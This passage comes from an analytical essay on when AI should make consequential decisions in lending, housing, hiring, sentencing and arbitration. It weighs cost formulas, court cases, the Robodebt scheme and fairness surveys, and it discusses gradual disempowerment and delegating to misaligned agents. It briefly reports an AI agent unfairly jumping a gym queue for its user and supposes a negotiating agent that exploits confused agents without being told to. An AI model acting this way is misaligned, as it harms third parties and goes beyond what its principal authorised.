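All five fields involve questions of both fact and judgment. An eviction case, for example, may require establishing whether a tenant paid in March and then judging whether to evict her just before her exams. A lender has to predict whether an applicant will default and decide how much risk to accept, but it can make that second decision once for all applicants. Schneier suggests that people might set the rules and machines apply them, sending the hard cases back to people. His distinction therefore supports leaving policy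 to people, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will look at each application. Sentencing is different because a judge has to weigh blame and character afresh in each case.

### Huq's objection: a right to a good machine

The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that a right to a human decision has any firm basis. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells a story that makes such a right attractive. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake surfaced only when one person checked. But Huq also describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from residents. The city went back to relying on human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes.

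Huq considers four grounds for the right:

- human decisions might be more accurate overall;
- people have an interest in taking part and in getting reasons;
- machines might fail to reason properly or to treat people as individuals;
- automation might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power.

He finds that none of them justifies a general right. He also points out that the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people design and build the machine, so the dispute is about when humans get involved.

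Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. This right would cover due process, privacy and equality. A score is calibrated in the narrow statistical sense if about 20% of the people it rates as a 20% risk default, but that would not be enough. If 200 of 1,000 borrowers default, a score that rates every one of them at 20% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. A lender can also check calibration only among the people it accepted (the "selective labels" problem), so an applicant who sued over a refusal would lack the data she needed most, on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

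Huq is also wary of letting each person appeal to a human. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. Suppose software marks 1,000 exams and gets 50 wrong. Ten of those 50 students appeal, and a teacher corrects eight of their grades. Forty students with correct grades also appeal, and the teacher wrongly raises 15 of theirs. The appeals have increased the number of wrong grades from 50 to 57. Huq proposes reviewing how the whole system performs and improving it. That should reduce future errors, but it would not have got Taylor her housing assistance in time.

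The two sides are closer than they first appear. Huq would keep machines away from morally charged judgments and from predicting outcomes that have no good measure. He thinks an employer without a good measure of job performance, for example, should give up machine evaluation. He also thinks many matters that now go to trial are unsuitable for machines. He would let software predict reoffending for a sentencing judge, but his exception for moral judgments would leave the question of what a defendant deserves to a human. His analysis covers only decisions by the state, so it mostly leaves out private lenders and landlords.

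The remaining decisions are made in large numbers on the basis of predictions. For hiring, Huq's argument is stronger, since neither mercy nor role-reversibility applies to a job application. Bail is harder because, although the judge's task is mostly prediction, the state is locking up someone whom no court has convicted, and that person has a strong claim to be heard.

### What people find fair

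Psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so courts have a practical reason to care whether the public sees machine judges as fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in September 2020 with 1,710 Americans. Each read one story in which a man called John Smith was denied a $2,500 refund for a camera, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

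Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Human deciders scored 0.47 points higher on average. A hearing added 0.30, and so, almost exactly, did a decision that people could follow. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people:

| Change in the bail story | Effect on fairness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.29 |
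| Decision people can follow | +0.30 |

John's hearing helped about as much before an algorithm as before a human, so participants did not think pleading with a computer was pointless. An algorithm that heard John and decided in a way he could follow scored about the same as a human who did neither.

Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Whether the decider understood John's perspective explained 12%, and whether John had a chance to make his case explained only 2%, which is surprising if one expects people to care most about being heard. Participants seem to have suspected that the algorithm was a worse judge, although they had just read that it was very accurate. These shares depend on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. Even if it is fair to add them up, about 30% of the gap is left over, which could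 include a feeling that machines simply should not judge people.

The gap was also about as large for the camera as for manslaughter. If people drew Schneier's line, we would expect them to mind the algorithm much less when the question was whether a lens had a smudge on it. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. This closed the gap, even when the judge barely examined the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. According to a seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), an earlier version of the study compared thorough and brief human review and found that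 brief review was enough.

The researchers call the danger "human-washing", meaning that a court could make a bad algorithm look fair by adding a nominal human. A judge who signs without reading has not heard John, considered mercy or formed any reasons of her own. If courts owe people a human decision, she hasn't given him one, and yet most participants were satisfied. (They were also reading about a stranger, and might have been more demanding about their own case.)

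Surveys show more resistance. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the newest to compare several of the five fields, surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in such decisions. About 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole. Resistance on loans was milder in a June 2026 YouGov poll, in which 25% said they would definitely or probably let AI decide on their own mortgage or loan without oversight. The difference may be because YouGov asked about respondents' own cases and the 25% includes people who were only probably willing. In the same poll, 55% would definitely not let AI decide whether they got a job, and 61% of workers would definitely not let it decide on lay-offs.

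The evidence on insurance is thin. Recamara (2026), in *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers*, reports that few people trust AI to decide claims, but the survey came from Insurity, which sells software to insurers. Comparable figures for leases seem to be missing.

Some of this resistance reflects doubts about the quality of AI decisions rather than an objection in principle. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), 75% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to bias or unfair treatment. Yet when asked whether it would increase or reduce discrimination, the largest group, 39%, were unsure. Better evidence might change their minds. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary that supports Huq, suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

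Familiarity with AI might also make people more willing to let it decide for them. In YouGov's poll, 52% of people who use AI daily would let it negotiate a major purchase for them, against 8% of those who never use it. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, and wider use has not so far made Americans as a whole like it more. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

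## The case for drawing the line by stakes and reversibility

Most people would presumably mind less if software refused them a store card than if it sent them to prison. Supporters of the third view therefore want humans to make the decisions where a mistake would do serious and lasting harm.

### What a decision costs

The view becomes clearer as a formula for the expected cost of one decision:

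expected cost = c + e × H × (1 − d × r)

Here c is the cost of deciding, e is the error rate, and H is the harm an uncorrected error does. With probability d, someone notices the error and challenges it, and the correction then undoes a share r of the harm. On average, corrections undo a share d × r of the harm.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding (c) | $100 | $1 |
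| Error rate (e) | 6% | 4% |
| Chance of a challenge (d) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of harm undone (r) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost if H is $20,000 | $760 | $729 |
| Expected cost if H is $50,000 | $1,750 | $1,821 |

When an error does $50,000 of harm, the AI costs more than the human even though it makes fewer mistakes, because people challenge only a tenth of its errors. After corrections, the average loss per decision is 3.3% of H for the human and 3.64% for the AI, where H is the harm from an error. The $99 the AI saves per decision outweighs this difference only while H is below about $29,000.

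The result depends heavily on d. An applicant might argue with a loan officer in person but never learn that a model had rejected her application, which would explain a low d for AI, but d could rise. If people challenged a fifth of the AI's errors instead of a tenth, the AI would be cheaper at any level of harm. A company therefore has a better case for automating its decisions if it makes them easy to contest.

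### Eldridge's disability benefits

American constitutional law has used a similar calculation for fifty years. In 1972, officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and stopped his benefits. He argued that the constitution entitled him to a hearing first. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that the answer depends on three factors:

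- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

These correspond roughly to H, e and c. A safeguard is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it prevents. In the invented example, using the human instead of the AI costs an extra $99 and prevents a loss of 0.34% of H. The prevented loss is $68 when H is $20,000, which doesn't justify the extra cost, and $170 when H is $50,000, which does.

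Eldridge lost partly because the harm was reversible. Anyone who won a later appeal received all the missed payments, so the only real loss was going without income in the meantime, although that could last more than a year. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting. Powell also thought a hearing would add less to a decision based on medical reports than to one based on whether a witness was telling the truth.

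The two sides disagreed about the error rate. Eldridge's supporters noted that 58.6% of appeals against reconsidered decisions succeeded. As a share of all denials, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% without the reversals officials made at the quicker first stage. None of these figures is the true error rate. Reversals don't include people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed. If only half of all those who wrongly lost benefits appealed, a 12.2% reversal rate would mean that about 24% of denials were wrong. But claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so some reversals did not mean that the first decision was a mistake.

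The ruling binds only the government, so a private landlord or lender has no constitutional duty to weigh these factors. Anyone who does weigh them has to assign a number to H, which is fairly easy for a lost deposit and very hard for a year in prison.

### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

If no correction can undo any of the harm, r is zero. The AI in the example then costs $1 plus 4% of H and the human costs $100 plus 6% of H, so the AI costs less however high the stakes are. The human can cost less only if a correction undoes more than about 77% of the harm, because the human's advantage was that people caught more of the mistakes. Supporters who want to keep irreversible decisions for humans therefore need a further argument. The best one is that nobody knows the AI's error rate very well, and it may be possible to measure it before doing something permanent.

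The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in 1974, for the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns only at the start of the second period how much each use of the land is worth. If B₀ is the later benefit of preserving the land and B₁ is the later benefit of developing it, then:

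option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

E means the average over all the possible outcomes. The first term is the value to an owner who waits and picks the better use once she knows which it is. The second is the value to an owner who ignores the chance to learn and picks whichever use looks better on average today. The first term is never smaller than the second, so the option value is never negative, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

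Suppose a housing authority could permanently replace its caseworkers with AI. The switch would save $0.5 million in the first year. After that, the authority would have a 60% chance of gaining $10 million and a 40% chance of losing $8 million, which is an average gain of $2.8 million. Switching now would therefore be worth $3.3 million on average. But the authority could instead keep its caseworkers for a year, test the AI alongside them, and switch only if the AI proved good. Waiting would be worth $6 million on average (60% of $10 million), even though the authority would give up the first year's saving.

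Waiting has value only if the authority learns something. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that option value depends on the chance of gathering new information. A trial that never found out what happened to refused applicants would teach the authority almost nothing, while people continued to suffer from the caseworkers' mistakes. Option value therefore supports a well-designed trial with an end date rather than an indefinite wait.

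### Undoing one decision and undoing the practice

In the housing example, the permanent step was getting rid of the caseworkers. The authority might be able to correct any single refusal within a month, but ten years later it might be unable to return to human decisions because the old staff had retired and nobody had trained new ones. A practice can therefore be hard to reverse even when each decision made under it is easy to correct.

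A firm can lose skills even if it keeps its staff. Sisodia argues that AI in finance can weaken apprenticeship by taking over the simple tasks that beginners use to develop judgment. Their output may improve faster than their ability to work without help. If so, the human error rate e will rise after a firm delegates decisions to AI, and the AI will look better in a later comparison even if it has not improved.

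Some AI researchers fear a similar change across society, which they call gradual disempowerment. Courts, companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run them, and those people can object or refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces them one job at a time, each step may be sensible on its own, yet people could eventually lose the power to change course. Evidence from a single bank or court can't confirm this prediction, because it is about the whole of society. Institutions can also reverse such changes, as Flint did with its water pipes.

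One inexpensive remedy is to send a random 5% of cases to human deciders, which would add about $5 to the average cost of a case in the invented example. This would keep some people in practice and show where their decisions differ from the AI's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) mentions preserving human skill as one goal a delegator might pursue alongside cost and quality.

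### When an agent may act alone

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are mainly concerned with AI agents that pass tasks to each other. They list eleven features of a task that matter for delegation, including criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how hard it is to check the result) and reversibility. If an agent fails at a reversible step, the system can give the step to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system has to stop or call a human. Agents could have standing permission for routine, low-stakes work, but in a field such as healthcare they would get permission for one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate.

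Sisodia combines stakes and reversibility into one scale and sets it against how well someone can check the output independently:

| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, hard to reverse | Humans decide, and AI mainly finds and organises information | AI may recommend, and a human must sign off |
| Low stakes, easy to reverse | AI assists, and people check its output before using it | AI may carry out selected actions within limits |

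Sisodia uses this matrix to explain why banks can automate document summaries earlier than credit approval. But Upstart's models approve most of its loans without a human at the company. This may be because a lender can check its approvals against repayments, but can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Approvals and refusals by the same model might therefore belong in different cells of the matrix.

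*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) replaces such categories with a threshold. An agent may act alone only if it is likely enough to have understood the task, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority. The required probability rises with the severity of the action. In the paper's example, an AI travel agent could act alone on a domestic trip if the new fare was at most $200 higher and the cabin was the same, but would have to ask about an international trip.

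The cost formula gives a rough idea of how steeply the threshold should rise. Suppose the AI can refer a case to a human who costs $100 and, for simplicity, never makes a mistake. With the AI's d and r from the example, an error costs 91% of H on average. The AI should then decide alone only if its chance of error is below 100/(0.91 × H). That is about 11% when H is $1,000, but only 0.55% when H is $20,000. This rule requires the AI to estimate its own chance of error very precisely, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident.

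Even for an agent that shops for its own user, how much to delegate depends on more than the stakes. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, want human oversight when someone buys a home or chooses a medical treatment. Yet they would let an agent do more of the choosing for a family health-insurance plan than for a sister's birthday present. A bad plan does more harm than a bad present, but it is easier to say in advance what a good plan would include.

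These frameworks mostly measure harm to whoever hands over the task. But a measure of harm used to choose which decisions a society should allow companies to automate has to include the applicant's loss.

### Delegating everything or delegating one kind of decision

An AI may also have different aims from the person who relies on it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that this difference matters far more when the person delegates everything than when they delegate one kind of decision.

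A principal who is willing to let an agent make any decision for her must expect the agent's choice to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself, in every possible decision. Herrmann and colleagues show that this requires near-perfect agreement. If she would prefer action *a* to action *b* after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer *a* as well. Otherwise, she might face a choice between just those two actions, and the agent would pick the wrong one.

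If Alice delegates only one kind of decision, her agent just has to do better than she would on average across the cases likely to come up. In one example, she can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gains her 2 on average. Bob, the possible agent, knows one number that is not in the box, but he values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. If Bob decides, she gets about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. If he shared her values, his information would raise her average to 2.33. She would still gain by letting him decide if their values differed by a small enough amount.

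The theorem supports drawing the line field by field. Good results on personal loans are a reason to let a model handle personal loans, but little evidence that it should assess insurance claims. The theorem doesn't count against AI in particular, because no human lawyer or financial adviser would meet the condition for delegating everything either. It also assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and goals, which real AI systems may lack. Herrmann and colleagues think this makes the problem even harder. They add that trial and error becomes a worse way to learn as the stakes rise, which is a reason to start with small and reversible decisions.

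### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear case of correlated error, in which hundreds of thousands of modest decisions went wrong together. The government used it to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. The scheme relied on "income averaging", simple arithmetic that needed no AI. It spread a person's income evenly over a longer period, although their benefits depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$20,800 in six months of full-time work, then claim benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging would give her an income of A$800 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have been working while on benefits.

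*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimated that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The number of victims is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts it at more than 500,000.

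Someone who assessed the stakes and reversibility of one debt at a time could well have approved the scheme, because the first estimate works out at about A$4,000 per person and money is the easiest loss to give back. With the invented figures from the earlier example, the automated decision is cheaper at that level of harm, at $147 against $232. But the real error rate was far above the 4% in that example, and much of the harm was not financial. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The New Daily (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some took their own lives.

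Appeals did not stop the scheme. The first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous rulings, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government continued to rely on averaging alone until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce all the debts based on averaging to zero. Victims received about A$112 million in 2022, and a court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The scheme was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, but The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4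 billion.

In principle, one shared mistake is easier to correct than thousands of separate ones. If each of 500 victims has an independent 1% chance of challenging it successfully, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. That success could lead to a correction for everyone, provided the institution has to act on it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends several measures that would help: agencies should bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, let independent experts examine the rules their software uses, and generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it.

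Officials also deserve much of the blame. The inquiry found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and a better formula would not have prevented that.

The formula counts only averages, so it misses the risk of correlated errors. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being wrong in 2% of cases and a 5% chance of being wrong in 42% of them. Its expected error rate is 4%, the same as the AI's in the example, but there is a 5% chance that it will make 4,200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. That would overwhelm an appeals office built to handle 400, so d and r would fall when people most needed them.

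### Who bears the loss

The same decision can have very different stakes for different people. Powell compared disability recipients as a group with welfare recipients as a group and concluded that disability recipients probably needed the money less. But a group average can hide large differences. According to a footnote in his opinion, families of disabled workers had an average of $4,862 in cash and similar assets in 1965, but half of them had $940 or less.

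Supporters can reply that an institution should sort cases by stakes before deciding who handles them. Suppose a wrong decision costs 90% of applicants $5,000 and the other 10% $200,000, an average of $24,500. Without sorting, the AI in the invented example would decide every case, at an average cost of about $893 per case. If a human decided only the high-stakes cases, the average would fall to about $835, so sorting would be worthwhile if it cost less than $58 per case. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended something similar when it said the benefits agency should record circumstances that make it hard for someone to respond to a demand. However, people in the most trouble may be the least able to tell an agency about it.

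Many small decisions can also add up to a serious harm. One rejection by one employer does an applicant little harm, but it matters much more if many employers use the same model. Armesto and Kolb similarly argue that an agent may have permission for each of several steps but not for all of them together, because the risks accumulate. The natural response is to assess the whole system as well as each decision. A lender that makes a million decisions a year, with $500 at stake in each, could hardly afford a human for every case. But if the AI's error rate were one percentage point higher than the lender believed, the extra harm would be about $5 million a year, enough to justify a good deal of spending on audits.

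The hardest problem is that the party that saves money is often not the one that suffers the harm. In the original example, with $20,000 at stake, switching from the human to the AI saved the institution $99 per decision but cost applicants as a group another $68, for a net saving of $31. Errors may also fall unevenly among applicants. An AI with an average error rate of 4% could be wrong for 13% of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants and 3% of everyone else. If the human was wrong for 6% of both groups, the smaller group would be worse off with the AI.

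A regulator could require that no group do worse than before, and that institutions compensate the people they wrongly refuse. In the example, the institution could pay the $68 and still be better off. But it would have to know whom to pay, and a lender can't tell which rejected applicants would have repaid, because it sees repayment only on the loans it makes (the "selective labels" problem).

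## The case for letting the parties choose: AI agents that sign and AI arbitrators

A regulator who wants to protect applicants has to guess how much risk they would accept for a faster or cheaper decision. People who choose AI can make that judgment themselves. Supporters of the fourth view therefore hold that a competent adult should be allowed to have an AI agent sign contracts for her, or to agree with an opponent that an AI will settle their dispute, even if a human would do the job better. They object only when someone imposes AI on her.

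Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, gives the clearest statement of this principle for courts. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture in Sydney, Vos (2026) defended a right to an independent and impartial human judge, which people give up only by "freely and fully informed consent". He sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to an AI arbitrator. Imposing a machine's ruling on unwilling parties in court is different, because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees everyone an independent and impartial tribunal. Vos thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he admits that some lawyers disagree. Either way, he thinks only legislation could remove the right to a human judge.

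Vos expects many litigants to choose machines to decide their cases once the machines prove reliable. He points out that eBay reportedly resolves 90% of its 60 million disputes a year without human intervention. This shows that people will put up with automated rulings, but it is weak evidence of informed consent, because few eBay users are likely to have studied the dispute rules before they bought something.

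Consent also meets some objections to AI decisions better than others. If a hearing exists to protect the litigant, she can presumably give it up, as people do whenever they settle a case. But if citizens should judge each other because that is how a democracy governs itself, a single defendant can't waive the requirement on everyone's behalf. Consent is therefore a stronger reason to allow an AI decision in a dispute over a builder's invoice than in a criminal trial.

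### Contracts that no human has read

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it for unpaid rent. The law treats the agent's actions as those of the person who uses it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. A program and a person can also form one. Ordinary contract law determines what the terms mean and whether either side can get out of the contract.

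UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties to a contract agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system to take them, even if the result surprises that person. The Model Law also offers countries an optional rule that the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

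Suppose a tenant tells her agent to pay at most $1,500 a month, and it signs a twelve-month lease at $1,800. If the landlord couldn't have known her limit, she very probably owes the full rent, $3,600 more over the year than she authorised. If the agent had offered $18,000 a month, the landlord should have realised something was wrong, and under the Model Law's rule he couldn't hold her to it. She could protect herself by having the agent tell every landlord that it isn't authorised to sign above $1,500 a month without her approval.

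Accepting a job commits her to less, since courts do not generally order people to work and many employees can leave at short notice. The larger risk is that she resigns from her old job and then finds that the agent has accepted a new one with the wrong hours. Her right to leave the new job won't get the old one back.

American law gives individuals some protection when they deal with a company's software. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a tenant who mistypes a figure on the landlord's system can cancel the deal if the system gave her no chance to correct the error, she acts promptly and she hasn't benefited from the deal. But the section covers errors made by the individual, so she would struggle to use it if her own AI agent made the error.

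The leading case on mistakes in trades between programs is Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, using a program that one of its directors had largely designed. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data. B2C2's program then sold ether at about 250 times the market price, because the director had set an extreme fallback price for when market data was missing. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

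Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 could not profit from their mistake. Under the law the court applied, such a mistake makes a contract void only if the other side knew about it. Since a program doesn't know anything in the relevant sense, the majority asked what its programmer had known and intended. He had not set the fallback price to exploit other traders' mistakes, so the contracts stood. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

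The majority's test suits programs that do what their authors wrote, but it suits language models less well because no author chose each of their actions. If a landlord had told his agent to look for confused agents and accept their offers quickly, those instructions would be good evidence against him. But if the model found this tactic without being told to, perhaps nobody had the knowledge that the test requires, and the tenant would be bound by the lease. The dissenting judge's question would protect her better, since a landlord who reads an absurd lease can see that it is absurd.

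She might also try to recover her loss from the company that supplied her agent. Vos chairs a British taskforce that published a legal statement in July 2026 on when AI developers and users are liable for harm under English law. He finds the legal position complex in the European Union and uncertain in the United States.

### Agents of unequal skill

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still get a poor deal. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,700 a month for a flat, and the landlord would accept anything above $1,400. Two equally good agents might settle near $1,550. If the tenant's agent is weaker and reveals her limit early, the landlord's agent could hold out for $1,680, and she would pay $1,560 more a year. Courts rarely undo a contract because one side bargained badly. She may not notice, since the rent is below her limit.

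A tenant who uses an AI agent has consented to using it, but not in any useful sense to being outmatched by the landlord's agent. A landlord with 500 flats can compare several agents and keep the one that gets the highest rents. The tenant signs one lease every year or two, so she can't tell whether a high rent was due to her agent or the market. Her consent would be better informed if someone tested agents against each other on identical deals and published the results.

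A deal between two willing parties can also harm other people. Vos mentions an Australian news story about an AI agent that improperly moved its user, Andrew, up the queue for gym classes. Andrew had chosen to use the agent, but the members who lost their places had not agreed to its use.

### When a platform refuses the agent

The rental website may also have a say, along with the tenant and the landlord. If the tenant's agent has to log in to her account there, the website might block it. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should control this access. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have software do what she may already do by hand, within the same limits. She must be able to withdraw that authority at any time.

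They argue that letting websites block agents freely will discourage developers from making useful ones. Suppose a developer could spend $60,000 adapting its agent to a rental site and thereby create $100,000 of value. Once the developer has spent the money, the site can threaten to block the agent unless the site gets half of that value. A developer who foresees this expects to spend $60,000 and get back $50,000, so it doesn't adapt the agent, even though doing so would have produced a net gain of $40,000 for the two of them and the agent's users combined.

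But with an unlimited right to use agents, developers would spend too little on preventing them from overloading sites or leaking other users' data, because developers don't bear all the resulting losses. Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. A website couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still block one that failed the standard, for instance because nobody could audit its actions. Their conclusions come from an economic model with illustrative simulations, and they acknowledge that the best arrangement depends on the kind of platform. The model does show that a person's consent to her own agent doesn't ensure it can act for her if a company in the middle can veto it.

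### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private arbitration, has made the most prominent attempt to offer AI rulings with the parties' consent. Its technology chief, Didia (2026), said in *Practical Exposure to AI*, a presentation for UNCITRAL, that the association wants to preserve party consent, among other things, as AI becomes part of arbitration.

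The association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no oral hearing. They trained it on the association's past construction awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples. Law360 (2025) reports about 1,400 training cases. The association has since opened the system to commercial disputes. Vos was unsure whether the upper limit on claims was $25,000 or $50,000, and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, don't mention a limit.

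Under those rules, a case proceeds as follows:

1. The claimant files online, agrees to the AI process and pays $2,500.
2. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract provides for that.
3. The claimant submits arguments and evidence, the other side answers, and the claimant may reply. Each has ten business days per step.
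4. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check and comment on its summaries.
5. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that arbitrator and the AI picks another.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human can approve it, edit it or rewrite it, and then signs it.

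The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards the arbitrator can correct slips such as a wrong sum, but can't reconsider the decision. The parties may agree at the start that the award will only be advisory.

How much the AI decides is less clear. *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's public web page for the system, describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries that makes no decisions on its own. But under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. The description in the rules seems more accurate, since a draft award has to name a winner. Anyone asked for fully informed consent should be given that description too.

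The parties check the AI's account of what they said, which should catch a misread invoice or an overlooked exhibit. They don't see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the AI understood every document but applied the wrong legal test, only the human arbitrator could catch the mistake before the award became final. (Whether people in that position really check is a separate question.)

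Parties also risk winning an award they can't enforce. Vos suggests that a court might refuse to enforce a machine-made award on grounds of public policy, which the main international treaty on arbitration and some national laws allow. The human signature should reduce that risk.

### Claimed savings and measured savings

The association advertises that the system cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%. Its page attributes similar figures to "early results" in construction cases, but doesn't include the number of cases or the method used to measure the savings.

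The original figures are open to doubt because they can't have come from completed live cases. AAA-ICDR (2025) promised cost savings of at least 35% in a leaflet dated 8 October, before the launch. The system had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The figures may have come from trials, which the law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* mentions, or from estimates, as Law360 describes them.

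Law firms also report different numbers. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, gives the association's estimated savings as 20–35% for time and 30–50% for cost. Akin reports that cases taking 60 to 75 days would need 30 to 45, a cut of 40–50%. But under the association's own timetable, a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or about 63 calendar days, if both sides use all their time, plus whatever time they get to comment on the summaries. Cases will finish sooner if the parties file early, but the association hasn't published data on how often they do.

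Even an accurate average could mislead, because parties choose whether to use the system. Two firms that want a quick answer to a simple question are more likely to opt in, and their case would have been fairly quick and cheap before a human too. A fair comparison would randomly assign an AI or human arbitrator to pairs of parties who had agreed to accept either. It should also assess the quality of the awards. Testing whether the AI agrees with past arbitrators would be easy, but a system trained on their awards may have learned their mistakes.

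### An arbitrator who used AI without asking

The parties in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case decided by Justice Martin Sheehan, had never agreed to the use of AI. Osman, a company that provides residential care in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority for beds it had kept available without payment. The authority had rejected a claim for back payment in 2021. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years later. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, ruled that the claim was too late.

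The only authorities supporting his own reasoning in the award were a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers he gave for the judgments belonged to unrelated cases. Nobody produced expert evidence that he had used AI, but the judge found it more likely than not that he had handed part of his authority to AI and failed to check the result.

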